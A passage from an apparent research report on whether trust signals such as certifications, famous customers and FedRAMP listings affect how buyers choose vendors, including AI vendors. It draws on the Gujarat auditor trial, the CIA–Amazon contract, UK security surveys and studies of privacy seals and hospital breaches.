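Popularity reinforced itself, so downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group. The hits also differed from world to world. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

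The researchers ran the experiment twice and changed only the layout. In the first version, songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, they appeared in a single column, and participants who could see the download counts found the most downloaded song at the top. Both the inequality and the unpredictability grew. The counts gave the same kind of information in both versions, so the ranking alone made the copying stronger. Designers of approved-vendor catalogues face a similar choice. When FedRAMP stopped showing reuse counts in July 2026, it moved its Marketplace a step towards the independent condition, whatever its reasons were.

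The participants were mostly teenagers choosing free songs, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about software contracts. Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be far stronger in real cultural markets, which have advertising, reviews and word of mouth, and offer many more than 48 products. The download counts swayed the outcome even though participants heard each song before deciding whether to download it. An insurer can't sample a vendor's security in the same way, which is another reason to expect more copying among buyers of AI.

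The experiment gives weaker evidence about why people copied. Some may have taken a high count as a sign of quality. Others may have used it to decide which songs to try first, or wanted to know what everyone else was listening to. The researchers describe the pattern as reminiscent of information cascades but not identical to them.

### What a trust label leads people to assume

In the urn game, earlier guesses are about the same question the next player has to answer, but a certificate is often about a different question from the buyer's. The urn and music experiments are therefore not evidence for or against the worry that buyers read "secure" as "safe".

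An experiment on labels can test whether a security badge also makes buyers trust an AI model's behaviour, if it asks about more than general trust. Suppose researchers recruit 600 purchasing managers and show them all the same description of an AI vendor. A third see no badge, a third see an ISO 27001 badge, and a third see the badge with a sentence explaining that it doesn't cover the model's behaviour. Everyone then rates the risk that the vendor leaks customer data and the risk that its model answers harmful requests.

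The badge should lower the first rating. If it also lowers the second, the managers have inferred something that the certificate doesn't cover. If the added sentence removes this effect in the third group, the managers had misunderstood the certificate's scope. If the effect remains, they understood the scope but assumed that a company careful about data is also careful about models. That inference might be reasonable, but only data on real vendors could settle whether it is. If managers were asked only "how much do you trust this vendor?", these effects would be combined and the result would be taken as evidence that labels work.

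Managers also have little at stake when they give a rating. A better experiment would give each manager a budget to buy the results of an independent test of the model. If managers who saw the badge bought the results less often, they would be relying on the endorsement instead of checking a property that nobody had examined.

Even a buyer who reads the scope correctly depends on the auditor to report honestly within it. A field experiment has studied auditors' honesty with real auditors and clients, under a regulator that could shut the clients down.

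### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required plants with high pollution potential to commission a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid a private firm, which visited in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and sent its report to the plant and the regulator.

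The rules already required audit teams to have technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor caught filing inaccurate reports could lose its licence. Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. A plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300 at the time), while proper sampling at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

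The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat to a reformed system for 2009 and 2010, while the other plants stayed under the existing system. The reform made four changes.

1. **Who chose the auditor.** The researchers matched auditors to plants at random. A plant could no longer look for a lenient auditor or dismiss a strict one.
2. **Who paid.** Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. The fee didn't depend on what they reported, and it was high enough to cover the cost of the work. Plants in the comparison group paid about 24,000 rupees on average.
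3. **Who checked the auditor.** Technical staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits and repeated a random 20% of the readings, typically within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that this could happen but not where.
4. **What accuracy earned.** In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average stayed at 45,000.

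The changes support one another. An auditor who earns more but faces no re-checks can keep the extra money without doing better audits. If plants still choose their auditors, auditors benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with re-checks. An auditor assigned by the regulator still can't do the work if the fee doesn't cover it.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured a sample of plants in the comparison group, which showed how inaccurate audits were under the old system. Auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for soot and other airborne particles, but the re-checks found 59% over it. Auditors had placed 73% of plants in a narrow band just under the limit, where a reading passes without attracting attention, and the re-checks found only 19% there.

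Under the reform, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. The table shows the results across all pollutants. The first three rows follow from the estimates in Duflo and colleagues, and the last two are calculated from them, assuming that auditors never reported a clean reading as a dirty one.

| | Plant hires the auditor | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to re-checks | 56% | 62% |
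| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |
| Chance that a reported pass was a true one | 66% | 92% |
| Likelihood ratio of a reported pass | 1.5 | 7 |

Under the old system, the regulator learned very little from a pass. Overall, 56% of plants' readings were within the limit, and among readings that received a pass, the share was only 66%.

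Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms active in the second year. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a passing reading under the reformed terms, which changed who hired and checked them. The improvement therefore can't be due to the reform attracting more honest firms.

The trial can't show how much each of the four changes contributed, because every plant in the reformed group got all of them together. The best evidence for a single change is for the accuracy bonus. Reported pollution at the reformed plants drifted down during the first year, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus began, with no such jump in the comparison group. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary from one plant to another.) This evidence relies on timing rather than random assignment, so something else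 that changed at the same time might have caused the jump. Weaker evidence suggests that the re-checks mattered by themselves. In the comparison group, auditors began to report more accurately after the colleges had re-measured one of their plants.

#### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers measured pollution at all the plants they could reach. On average, plants under the reformed system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less than the others. Nearly all of the difference came from water pollution, which was 0.30 standard deviations lower, while the difference in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group also widened the gap. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the average effect fell to between 0.11 and 0.14. They argue that the high readings were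 genuine because those plants had long records of violations.

The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which may not be a real change. The plants that cut their pollution were the dirtiest, and they were still over the limit afterwards.

The regulator's habits explain this. It threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where a plant was less than 50% over. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest report, and better audits changed plants' behaviour only where the regulator was prepared to act on them.

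Duflo and colleagues put the cost of the reform at about $1,300 per plant and its benefits at about $7,300, though they call these figures far from definitive. They also warn that the trial lasted only two years. Over a longer period, the plants or auditors might have found ways to win over the people doing the re-checks.

### How far this carries over to corporate buyers of AI

The Gujarat experiment is the most relevant of these to AI vendors because it tested the arrangement used for SOC 2 reports and FedRAMP assessments, in which the company being examined picks and pays the examiner. Microsoft did this for its government cloud. Duflo and colleagues think this conflict of interest exists in every market for third-party audits.

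The share of false findings in SOC 2 reports could easily differ from 29%, though. Large accounting firms have more to lose from a scandal than a small pollution auditor does. The researchers accept that a few big firms with reputations to protect may report more honestly, but they add that recent American experience shows reputation isn't enough without oversight. A buyer can use one test from Gujarat without waiting for a trial. If a vendor's audit was priced below the cost of the hours needed to do it properly, the auditor probably skipped something.

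The re-checks used in Gujarat are harder to copy for AI vendors. In Gujarat, a second team could put a probe in the same chimney and compare its reading with the first. Parts of a security audit allow something similar. A second firm could take a fresh list of a vendor's staff accounts and count how many lack a secure login. Evaluators could also repeat a published test on the same version of a model, if the developer still makes it available. But an opinion that a company manages its AI risks adequately can't be checked against a second measurement, so auditors could slant such opinions without much fear of being caught.

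Private buyers also lack the regulator's power to close a plant. They can refuse to renew a contract, but that works only if they read the report and can manage without the vendor. Otherwise, honest reports might have little effect on vendors' security, just as they had little effect on plants slightly over the limit.

The copying experiments apply less directly to companies choosing an AI vendor. Participants decided alone and quickly, with little at stake, whereas a company's choice may take a committee several months. The experiments also left out the fear of blame, the federal presumption of adequacy and the savings from sharing a review. The urn game therefore shows that learning from others can produce copying without those motives, but it can't show what share of copying among real companies comes from learning.

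It is hard to say whether companies would copy more or less than students. A firm with its own security team has better private information than a student holding one coloured ball, but it may trust that information too much, as the students did. A small firm with no security staff has almost no information of its own to weigh against a famous customer's endorsement. The experiments suggest that the small firm would copy the famous customer, and that it would usually be right to, as long as that customer had done some checking itself.

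## Market data and surveys on whether endorsements raise adoption

The best-known case of a famous customer reassuring other buyers is the CIA's 2013 contract with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division. At the time, many companies doubted that an online bookseller could protect sensitive data. According to the usual story, those doubts faded after the CIA bought from Amazon, and other customers followed. The case is unusually well documented because IBM, the losing bidder, challenged the award, and the CIA's scores became public during the dispute.

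### The CIA's contract with Amazon

The CIA invited bids in June 2012. It wanted an established provider to copy its public cloud, the pool of computers that any customer can rent, onto government premises and run it there for all 17 US intelligence agencies. Five companies bid. AT&T and Microsoft protested against the entry requirements, and the CIA removed the wording they objected to. The choice eventually came down to Amazon and IBM, which had a much longer record of government work. Judge Thomas Wheeler (2013), in *Amazon Web Services, Inc. v. The United States*, set out how the CIA had rated the two bids:

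| | Amazon | IBM |
|---|---|---|
| Technical approach, demonstration | Very good | Marginal |
| Technical approach, written | Exceptional | Very good |
| Service guarantees | Very good | Satisfactory |
| Management | Satisfactory | Very good |
| Confidence from past performance | High | Moderate |
| Security | Pass | Pass |
| Overall risk of the proposal | Low | High |
| Evaluated price | $148.06 million | $93.9 million |

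The CIA signed with Amazon on 14 February 2013, although Amazon's evaluated price was 58% higher than IBM's. That price covered a start-up task and six sample workloads. GAO's decision on IBM's protest, *IBM-U.S. Federal* (2013), gives the well-known $600 million as the maximum the CIA could order during a base period of just under five years, although press reports spread it over as many as ten.

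IBM protested to GAO, which rules on disputes over federal contracts, and won on two points. The first concerned a sample workload that involved processing 100 terabytes of data. IBM's final bid priced a single run through the data, while its first bid and everyone else's had assumed that the machines would run all year. The CIA scaled IBM's price up to a year of continuous work. GAO accepted the CIA's reading of the instructions, but found that the CIA didn't know how many runs Amazon's price covered and so couldn't compare the two prices fairly.

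The second point concerned a promise bidders had to make to keep the software they supplied free of viruses. After choosing Amazon, the CIA agreed to limit the promise to software that Amazon had developed itself. GAO held that the CIA should have offered all the bidders the same change. GAO rejected a further complaint that the CIA had ignored news reports of Amazon's service outages. The evaluators knew about the reports but thought the reports had too little detail to justify a lower score.

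In June 2013 GAO recommended that the CIA reopen the bidding. Amazon submitted a new bid and sued to stop the process. Judge Wheeler ruled in its favour on 7 October, within hours of the hearing. He held that IBM never had a chance of winning, so the errors GAO had found couldn't have harmed it. He also wrote that IBM appeared to have manipulated its price to give itself grounds for a protest, which IBM strongly disputed. He agreed with the CIA that the virus clause was redundant. IBM at first said it would appeal (Nextgov, *Judge rules for Amazon Web Services over IBM in CIA cloud case*, 2013), but it dropped its challenge at the end of the month (Russell-Kraft, *IBM Backs Out Of $600M CIA Cloud Contract Row With Amazon*, 2013). The new cloud went live in August 2014.

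### What other buyers could learn from it

The CIA scored security as pass or fail, and both Amazon's and IBM's proposals passed. Amazon won because its technology did better in the CIA's evaluation. A company that preferred Amazon to IBM because the CIA had found Amazon safe was therefore misreading the decision.

The CIA had also approved a different system from the one Amazon sold to everyone else. The agency needed much more security than AWS typically provided, and it would be the first AWS customer to have the servers on its own premises (Greene, 2013, *Amazon shifted strategy in pursuit of CIA contract*). A bank that rented space in Amazon's public cloud would share the underlying design but not the CIA's buildings or firewall, so the CIA's approval was better evidence about Amazon's engineering than about how safe the bank's data would be.

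Outsiders learned more from this decision than from most. The cascade model assumes that others can see whether a buyer purchased, but not how confident the buyer was. But anyone who read the opinion could see that the CIA had paid over 50% more to get Amazon. The CIA paid that premium for ease of use and technical quality, though, and on security readers could learn only that Amazon had received a "pass".

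### What people said the contract would do

In August 2013, during the dispute, the analyst James Staten of the research firm Forrester called the contract a "lighthouse win". He told Greene, "It will say to other clients that this is safe." WRAL TechWire carried a similar prediction that the contract might open the government market because it weakened the argument that the cloud wasn't secure. Both were informed guesses made before the CIA's cloud existed.

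Darrow (2015), in *Intelligence community loves its new Amazon cloud*, reported that Andy Jassy, then head of AWS, said security-conscious companies had reasoned that if Amazon was good enough for the CIA, "it's probably good enough for us". Jassy was in a position to know, since he dealt with these customers. He also had an obvious interest in repeating the story, and the article names no customers and gives no sales figures.

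The same quotation appeared the next year in FCW's *CIA commits to the cloud*, a retrospective by the trade publication that had first reported the contract. FCW wrote that "industry experts" expected the project to encourage other agencies, and then quoted Jassy, who was selling the service. In 2017 Max Peterson of AWS called the contract "the shot heard around the cloud" in an Amazon-sponsored interview for SiliconANGLE's *CIA's move to cloud a game changer for public sector*. A reader who came across all three articles might count three confirmations, but all of them came from Amazon.

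Even if Jassy's account is accurate, it doesn't explain why the customers were reassured. Darrow writes that the CIA's choice gave other companies "cover" to follow, a word that fits the blame-avoidance explanation better than the cascade. An IT manager who already wanted to use Amazon might have mentioned the CIA to a nervous board without learning anything from the contract.

### What Amazon's growth can show

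Amazon was well ahead of its rivals before the contract could have had much effect. In August 2013, five months after the news broke, Greene reported an estimate from the research firm Gartner that AWS had more than five times the combined computing capacity of its next 14 rivals. Analysts estimated its revenue at roughly $3 billion a year. In December 2013, CRN's *Forget Delivery Drones* gave AWS 35% of the market for rented computing infrastructure, against 5% for IBM.

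Amazon was also already pursuing large companies. CRN notes that AWS had 75 sales jobs open in February 2013, a month before the contract became public, and that its customers included Samsung, Nokia and Unilever. AWS was also cutting its prices so often that Microsoft had promised to match the cuts. Those lower prices could attract customers whether or not they had heard about the CIA contract.

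Amazon's cloud growth the following year doesn't show whether the CIA contract attracted other customers. *The Details About the CIA's Deal With Amazon*, a 2014 magazine account, cites a Gartner figure of 67% growth in Amazon's cloud revenue in the first quarter of that year. On sales of about $3 billion, that rate would add about $2 billion a year. The contract could have brought in at most about $127 million a year if the CIA had spent the entire $600 million evenly over the base period, or $60 million a year if it had spread the money over ten years. So nearly all the growth came from other customers, and the CIA's cloud hadn't opened yet.

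Some of those customers may have bought because of the CIA, but the 67% figure can't show how many. An outsider would need to know whether growth sped up after March 2013, and Amazon didn't publish its cloud revenue separately at the time.

Amazon's lead over its rivals is no better as a test. The 2014 article gives AWS 83% of the infrastructure market, up from an earlier figure of 35%, but the 83% probably describes computing capacity, since a company with five times the capacity of all its rivals combined has five-sixths of the total, or 83%. If so, Amazon's lead had hardly changed since 2013. The contract could still have had a large effect. John Pirc, a former CIA researcher, told the magazine that the agency's decision removed the idea "that cloud isn't secure". If buyers took it that way, they would have become more willing to buy from IBM and Microsoft as well, and Amazon's lead could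 have stayed the same while the whole market grew.

Amazon's sales records could have provided a better answer. Suppose that in the year after the news, its sales to banks and hospitals, which worry most about security, grew by 90%, while sales to games studios grew by 60%. If sales to both groups had grown at the same rate the year before, the 30-point difference would be a rough estimate of the contract's effect on buyers worried about security, since the price cuts would have helped both groups. The estimate would be too high if the new sales staff had concentrated on banks, and too low if the CIA's choice had also reassured games studios.

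#### A gain in capability

The contract did help Amazon in a way that had little to do with reputation. For much of the following decade, AWS was the only commercial cloud provider that met the intelligence agencies' requirements for top-secret data, according to Nextgov's *A decade-old risk led to 'phenomenal partnership'*. Software companies such as Salesforce and Palantir became its partners partly because it could run their products on networks cut off from the internet.

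Later intelligence contracts are weak evidence of copying. The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence, gave AWS a cloud contract worth $10 billion. But the CIA's cloud had served the NSA and the other intelligence agencies from the beginning, so the NSA already knew AWS's work. When the CIA replaced the original contract in 2020, it chose five companies, including IBM, to compete for the work.

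We can therefore credit the contract with the revenue it brought in, Amazon's head start in top-secret work, and an easy answer for Amazon's sales staff to give customers who doubted its security. That answer may have been worth a lot of money, but nobody outside Amazon can say how much, because the company was growing fast, cutting prices and hiring salespeople at the same time.

### FedRAMP's numbers

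FedRAMP gives a larger sample than a single contract, and GAO has counted how often agencies used it. The table covers the 24 largest agencies, and its counts include both those that sponsored a service and those that later reused the review.

| Date | Uses of FedRAMP authorizations | Average growth per year since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | 390 | |
| July 2019 | 926 | 51% |
| April 2023 | 1,478 | 13% |

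The growth rates are calculated from GAO's counts. There were 300 authorized services in April 2023, so at most about 300 of the 1,478 uses were first approvals and at least about 1,178 were reuse. That reuse probably saved agencies a lot of work.

A bill in the U.S. Congress cited GSA data showing that agencies had reused the authorizations of 239 providers more than 2,700 times by the end of fiscal year 2021. That is almost twice GAO's total for a date 18 months later, so the two counts must measure different things. GSA may have included smaller agencies or counted separate offices within a department.

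Neither count shows that authorization raises adoption, because agency demand for a service also made it more likely to be authorized. On the traditional route, a provider needed an agency that already wanted its service. GAO describes a second route, now closed, in which a board of officials from three agencies chose which providers to review, partly based on how widely agencies already used their services.

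Federal agencies are also supposed to buy only authorized services, so an authorization works partly as a licence to sell to them, but agencies don't always comply. In 2019 GAO reported that 15 of the 24 agencies didn't always use FedRAMP. In late 2022 nine agencies, including GSA, which runs the programme, told OMB that they were using cloud services without an authorization. The two numbers come from different questions, so they don't show that compliance improved. The Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that some of the unauthorized services met a specific need and that others were older than the programme. Evidently agencies will sometimes buy a service without the endorsement if they want it badly enough.

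#### Did the presumption of adequacy increase reuse?

If the presumption causes copying, reuse should have jumped after it became law in December 2022. GAO's last count came only four months later, too soon to show much. FedRAMP still tracks reuse internally and could check for a jump today, but outsiders no longer see the figures.

The number of approved services is still public and has grown quickly. GSA (2025) announced 114 authorizations in fiscal year 2025 by that July, more than double the previous year's total. MeriTalk's *FedRAMP Hits 500 Authorized Cloud Services* reported 502 services in the first half of 2026, and the Marketplace listed 557 in November, including 37 certified by FedRAMP under the new 20x rules. The programme's director, Pete Waterman, told MeriTalk that the aim was to have thousands within a few years. These figures don't measure how many customers the approval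 brings.

### Separating the endorsement from the money

A government contract gives a vendor income, experience and publicity. If the vendor then grows, it might be because other buyers noticed the approval, or because the vendor spent the money on a better product. Amazon's contract brought all three, as does a FedRAMP listing that comes with an agency's order.

A researcher can isolate the effect of an endorsement only by comparing vendors that differ in the endorsement but are otherwise similar. The surge in FedRAMP approvals may allow such a comparison. Suppose 100 similar vendors applied at about the same time, and 50 got their listing a year earlier than the rest only because of their place in the queue. If the early group's sales to private companies rose by 30% that year and the late group's by 25%, the listing raised sales growth by about five percentage points. Vendors that never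 applied would make a worse comparison, because companies that seek a federal listing may be growing faster anyway.

The 20x route makes it possible to test the effect of the listing alone, because a vendor can now get certified before any agency has bought its service. If its private sales rise after certification but before it has any federal income, the government's money can't be the cause. The listing might not be the cause either, since vendors also tend to tighten their security and advertise more when they get certified.

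When a government body turns against a vendor, as the Pentagon did when it designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, the case can provide similar evidence on whether official disapproval lowers adoption. Researchers would again have to separate customers who lost confidence from those whom the decision legally barred from buying.

### How many buyers check at all

Copying should matter most if few buyers look into vendors themselves. The best evidence on this comes from a UK survey, the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), commissioned by the government's technology department (DSIT) and the Home Office. No vendor paid for it. The polling company Ipsos interviewed a random sample of 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025, excluding sole traders and businesses with no computers or online presence.

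Only 15% of the businesses had reviewed the security risks posed by their immediate suppliers, and 6% had looked further along the supply chain. The law firm Slaughter and May's *Government publishes the 2025 Cyber Security Breaches Survey* gives the previous year's figures as 14% and 7%, so there has been little change. Larger businesses check much more often:

| Size of business | Reviewed immediate suppliers |
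|---|---|
| 1 to 9 employees | 12% |
| 10 to 49 employees | 22% |
| 50 to 249 employees | 30% |
| 250 or more employees | 48% |

The figure for large businesses comes from 155 firms, so the true share could easily be eight points higher or lower. Even so, about half of Britain's large businesses don't review their suppliers' security. The pattern fits the shared-savings theory, in which small buyers copy most. It also fits the explanation that very small firms have nobody to review suppliers. Among the smallest businesses, only 3% of the people responsible for cyber security had an IT job.

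DSIT also asked how much security counted when a business bought software:

| Answer | Businesses |
|---|---|
| To a large extent | 22% |
| To some extent, but not a major concern | 20% |
| Not a major concern, because they buy from established companies | 38% |
| Not at all | 12% |
| Don't know | 7% |

The most common answer, at 38%, comes closest to describing buyers who treat a vendor's reputation as a reason not to check. The figure is hard to interpret because the answer combines "security isn't a major concern" with "we buy from established companies". No answer fits a buyer who cares a lot about security and therefore sticks to well-known vendors. Respondents also weren't asked what makes a company "established", which could be a certificate, a famous customer, or just a well-known name.

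Formal endorsements seem to play only a small part in these decisions. Cyber Essentials is a British government-backed certificate for basic security controls. Only 17% of businesses recognised it when interviewers named it, which limits how many buyers it can reassure. Only 5% of businesses held the certificate, although 24% reported having the technical controls it covers. Even if every holder is among that 24%, about four in five businesses that reported having the controls have no certificate, so its absence is only weak evidence against a supplier.

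The share of large businesses holding the certificate rose from 21% to 35% in a year, which may mean they are starting to take it more seriously. The survey doesn't show whether they got it because customers had asked for it.

#### Buying AI

DSIT found that 31% of businesses were using AI, adopting it or actively considering it. Of these, 24% had cyber security practices to manage the risks, or about 7% of all businesses. The figure does not show whether they had examined a particular AI vendor or tested its model. A company that trains its staff not to paste customer records into a chatbot could report such practices without having looked at the vendor.

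In a 2026 survey of 56 venture capitalists, Papakonstantinou and colleagues report that 14% rated their risk assessment as good and only 27% thought their firm had in-house expertise on responsible AI. Venture capitalists should be relatively good at judging AI companies, since they invest in them. The sample is small, so those percentages represent about 8 and 15 people.

The respondents were also volunteers. Reframe Venture (2025), which ran the survey with ImpactVC and the Project Liberty Institute, advertised for participants in its newsletter when it had 50 responses and hoped to reach 100. Investors who care about responsible AI were presumably more likely to reply, so the finding that 73% see a financial benefit in it probably overstates the share among investors generally. The low figures for expertise are more convincing, because we'd expect people interested in the subject to know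 more about it than their colleagues do.

The survey's backers weren't AI vendors, but they have a stake in the result. *Pioneering VC Survey* (Fehlinger, 2026), an announcement for the Project Liberty Institute, reports that over 90% of respondents saw major investment opportunities in responsible AI infrastructure, including assurance systems. Papakonstantinou and colleagues, who published through the Digital Trust Council, argue for a new certification scheme, so investors' difficulty in judging AI companies supports their case.

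The survey's figures have also spread widely for such a small sample. UK Private Capital (2026), an industry body, repeated the 73% and 14% figures and said the research drew on 18 months of contact with more than 200 funds and 80 investors in such funds, which together manage over $6 trillion. *ImpactAlpha's VCs agree responsible AI is good business* gives the same background. Those funds and investors took part in events and discussions, but the percentages come from 56 people. Someone who saw the figures in a paper, a trade newsletter and a press release could easily mistake them for three separate findings.

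### Why the surveys and the sales data don't meet

Buyers say they care more about safety than their purchasing suggests. In the British survey, 72% of businesses said cyber security was a high priority for their senior managers, but only 22% gave it much weight when buying software. All large businesses said it was a high priority, but 69% gave it much weight when buying software and 48% reviewed their suppliers. Many of the venture capitalists believed that responsible AI pays, but few could assess it. Papakonstantinou and colleagues concede that buyers often decide on price, convenience, speed or brand, and that a certificate will have little commercial effect unless purchasing rules, insurers or investors take it into account.

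Sales figures show what buyers did, but not why. Amazon's revenue could have grown 67% because new customers followed the CIA or because they noticed the price cuts. The closest thing to evidence of their reasons is Jassy's memory of what customers told him, and customers don't always give a salesperson their real reasons. A buyer who mentions the CIA may have decided on price, and one who says "we only use established companies" may be relying on endorsements without knowing it.

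Vendors already have some records that could help compare what buyers say with what they do. A SOC 2 report usually goes only to customers who ask for it, so a vendor can tell which customers requested the report before signing and which signed having seen no more than the logo.

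## Statistical studies of whether certified vendors are safer

Choosing a vendor for its certification logo is reasonable if certified vendors have fewer failures than similar uncertified ones. Researchers can check this without seeing how the certifier works. They need a list of certificate holders, a comparison group, and a record of what later went wrong at each firm. That record is the hardest to get, because firms keep many failures quiet and never notice others.

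### TRUSTe's privacy seal

In the 2000s many websites, including Microsoft's and eBay's, displayed a badge from TRUSTe, a company that certified their privacy practices. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared sites with and without the badge, using data from the firm SiteAdvisor. SiteAdvisor's software typed a different email address into each form it found on a website and counted the messages each address received. It also installed the programs that sites offered, each on a separate virtual computer, and scanned for spyware.

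Edelman combined these ratings with the member lists of TRUSTe and a rival, BBBOnLine, for about half a million popular sites. The shares in the last column are calculated from his counts.

| | Rated trustworthy | Rated untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 284 | 3 | 1.0% |
| No BBBOnLine privacy seal | 515,898 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

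Trustworthy sites obtained the TRUSTe seal less than half as often as untrustworthy ones, a likelihood ratio of about 0.45. About 95% of certified sites were trustworthy, but a visitor who saw the seal should still have more than doubled their estimate of the odds that the site was untrustworthy.

Edelman's explanation is adverse selection. A bad site could get the seal easily because TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' descriptions of themselves, and its rules didn't limit the software a site offered or the email it sent. The first rule on its list, that people must be able to unsubscribe from emails, only repeated a federal law. A bad site was also unlikely to lose the seal. TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. It had revoked two certificates in ten years. One member, Maxmoolah, offered "free" gifts to people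 who signed up, and a test address given to the site received 485 emails a week.

The membership also got worse over time. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy. Untrustworthy sites made up 1.8% of 1,467 members two years later and 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. The last figure is below 5.4%, probably because it includes members with few visitors. Edelman suggests that reputable founding companies gave the seal a good name, which worse sites then exploited while users were slow to notice. He judged the early members by how their sites behaved years later, so the trend depends on the assumption that good sites stayed good.

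TRUSTe's members tended to run complex sites, where an automated test can find more faults. When Edelman compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, the link between the seal and bad behaviour was weaker but still statistically significant. TRUSTe replied that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy and sometimes erred towards calling sites untrustworthy. It added that two of the four bad members Edelman had named were no longer in its programme and that a third had appeared on its list through a database error. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

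SiteAdvisor's results show that the seal was a poor guide to what most visitors cared about, but they don't prove that TRUSTe misapplied its own rules. TRUSTe is right that the scope differed, because SiteAdvisor looked for spam and spyware, while TRUSTe certified how sites described and handled personal data.

BBBOnLine did better, which Edelman attributes to closer checks. Applicants had to belong to a local Better Business Bureau, which handles complaints about companies, and have a satisfactory complaints record. But the result rests on three bad sites, compared with about seven expected at the average rate, and Edelman's estimate isn't statistically significant. Among sites with forms or downloads, the estimate for BBBOnLine is negative, just short of significance. The safest conclusion is that stricter entry rules kept the seal from attracting large numbers of bad sites.

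### Hospitals that buy security and hospitals that use it

US hospitals must report many of their data breaches, which makes them easier to study than most companies. *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (Angst, Block and colleagues, 2017) followed more than 5,000 hospitals from 2005 to 2013, a period with 938 breaches. The researchers counted each hospital's security technologies, from firewalls to fingerprint readers, every year. Hospitals with more technologies had more breaches, the opposite of what the researchers expected.

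The researchers' explanation is that some hospitals bought security for show. Emily Block, one of the researchers, compared these hospitals to a homeowner who puts up the alarm company's sign but never switches on the alarm (University of Alberta, *Integrating IT security into corporate culture is hard to do well*, 2018). Nobody had recorded which hospitals really used their systems, so the researchers fitted a model that assumes two hidden groups, each with its own breach trend, and estimates how likely each hospital is to be in each one.

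Angst and colleagues compared two groups of hospitals, which they called "symbolic" and "substantive" adopters of security technology. The chance of a breach rose steeply among symbolic adopters, and it rose faster in those with more of the technology. Among substantive adopters, it levelled off after 2006. More technology didn't reduce breaches in either group, so the apparent benefit of using it properly was that the chance of a breach stopped rising.

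The argument is partly circular, since the model sorted hospitals by their breaches and the researchers then concluded that symbolic adopters had more breaches. They found better support by checking whether a hospital's other traits predicted its group. Six of the seven traits did, in the direction they had expected. For example, small, old and for-profit hospitals were more likely to be symbolic adopters. But those hospitals might have more breaches for other reasons, such as a shortage of IT staff.

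The symbolic group also seems to be small. The model estimated that by 2013 symbolic adopters' yearly chance of a breach was about 38 percentage points higher than the other group's, yet only 2% of all hospitals had a breach that year. Both figures can be right only if at most about one hospital in twenty was a symbolic adopter. The "symbolic" label may therefore describe just a few hospitals that had repeated breaches.

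In *Meaningful Healthcare Security*, Kwon and Johnson (2018) studied hospital attestation, which is closer to a certificate. As part of a federal push for electronic health records, hospitals could attest that they had met standards called "meaningful use", which included protecting patients' data. Kwon and Johnson matched hospitals that attested with similar ones that hadn't, and compared how breaches changed in each group. With invented numbers, if breaches fell from 10 to 7 among attesting hospitals and from 10 to 9 among their matches, the estimated effect of attestation would be two fewer breaches.

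Hospitals that attested had fewer breaches by outsiders in the short term, but no further improvement the following year. Accidental breaches by their own staff rose at first and later fell. Attestation was not linked to malicious breaches by staff. Staff struggling with new systems could explain the early rise in accidents, and Angst and colleagues suggest the same problem at their hospitals. Matching the hospitals makes this better evidence than a plain comparison of certified and uncertified ones, but matching can only balance recorded characteristics. For example, it may not account for managers deciding to take security seriously in the same year they attested.

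### How a useful certificate can look harmful

Angst and colleagues also suggest that hospitals with more security might have more breaches because they may have more data worth stealing, and because publicity about their defences may attract hackers who want to boast about defeating them. If large targets are also the firms most likely to get certified, certified firms can have more breaches even if certification makes each of them safer.

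Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 1,000 vendors and certification halves a vendor's yearly chance of a breach. Large vendors attract more attacks and mostly get certified because their customers ask for it.

| | Certified vendors | Their breaches | Uncertified vendors | Their breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 150 | 15 (10%) | 50 | 10 (20%) |
| Small | 100 | 2 (2%) | 700 | 28 (4%) |
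| All | 250 | 17 (6.8%) | 750 | 38 (5.1%) |

A buyer choosing between two large vendors should pick the certified one, because it is half as likely to have a breach. A researcher who looked only at the bottom row would conclude instead that certification raises the risk of a breach by a third.

Comparing vendors of the same size solves that problem, but it doesn't account for breaches that nobody records. Suppose certification halves the breach rate, from 20% to 10% among large vendors and from 4% to 2% among small ones. Suppose also that certified vendors have better monitoring and notice 90% of their breaches, while uncertified ones notice only half. The recorded rates would then be 10% for uncertified and 9% for certified large vendors, and 2% and 1.8% for small ones. Certification would seem to prevent only one breach in ten.

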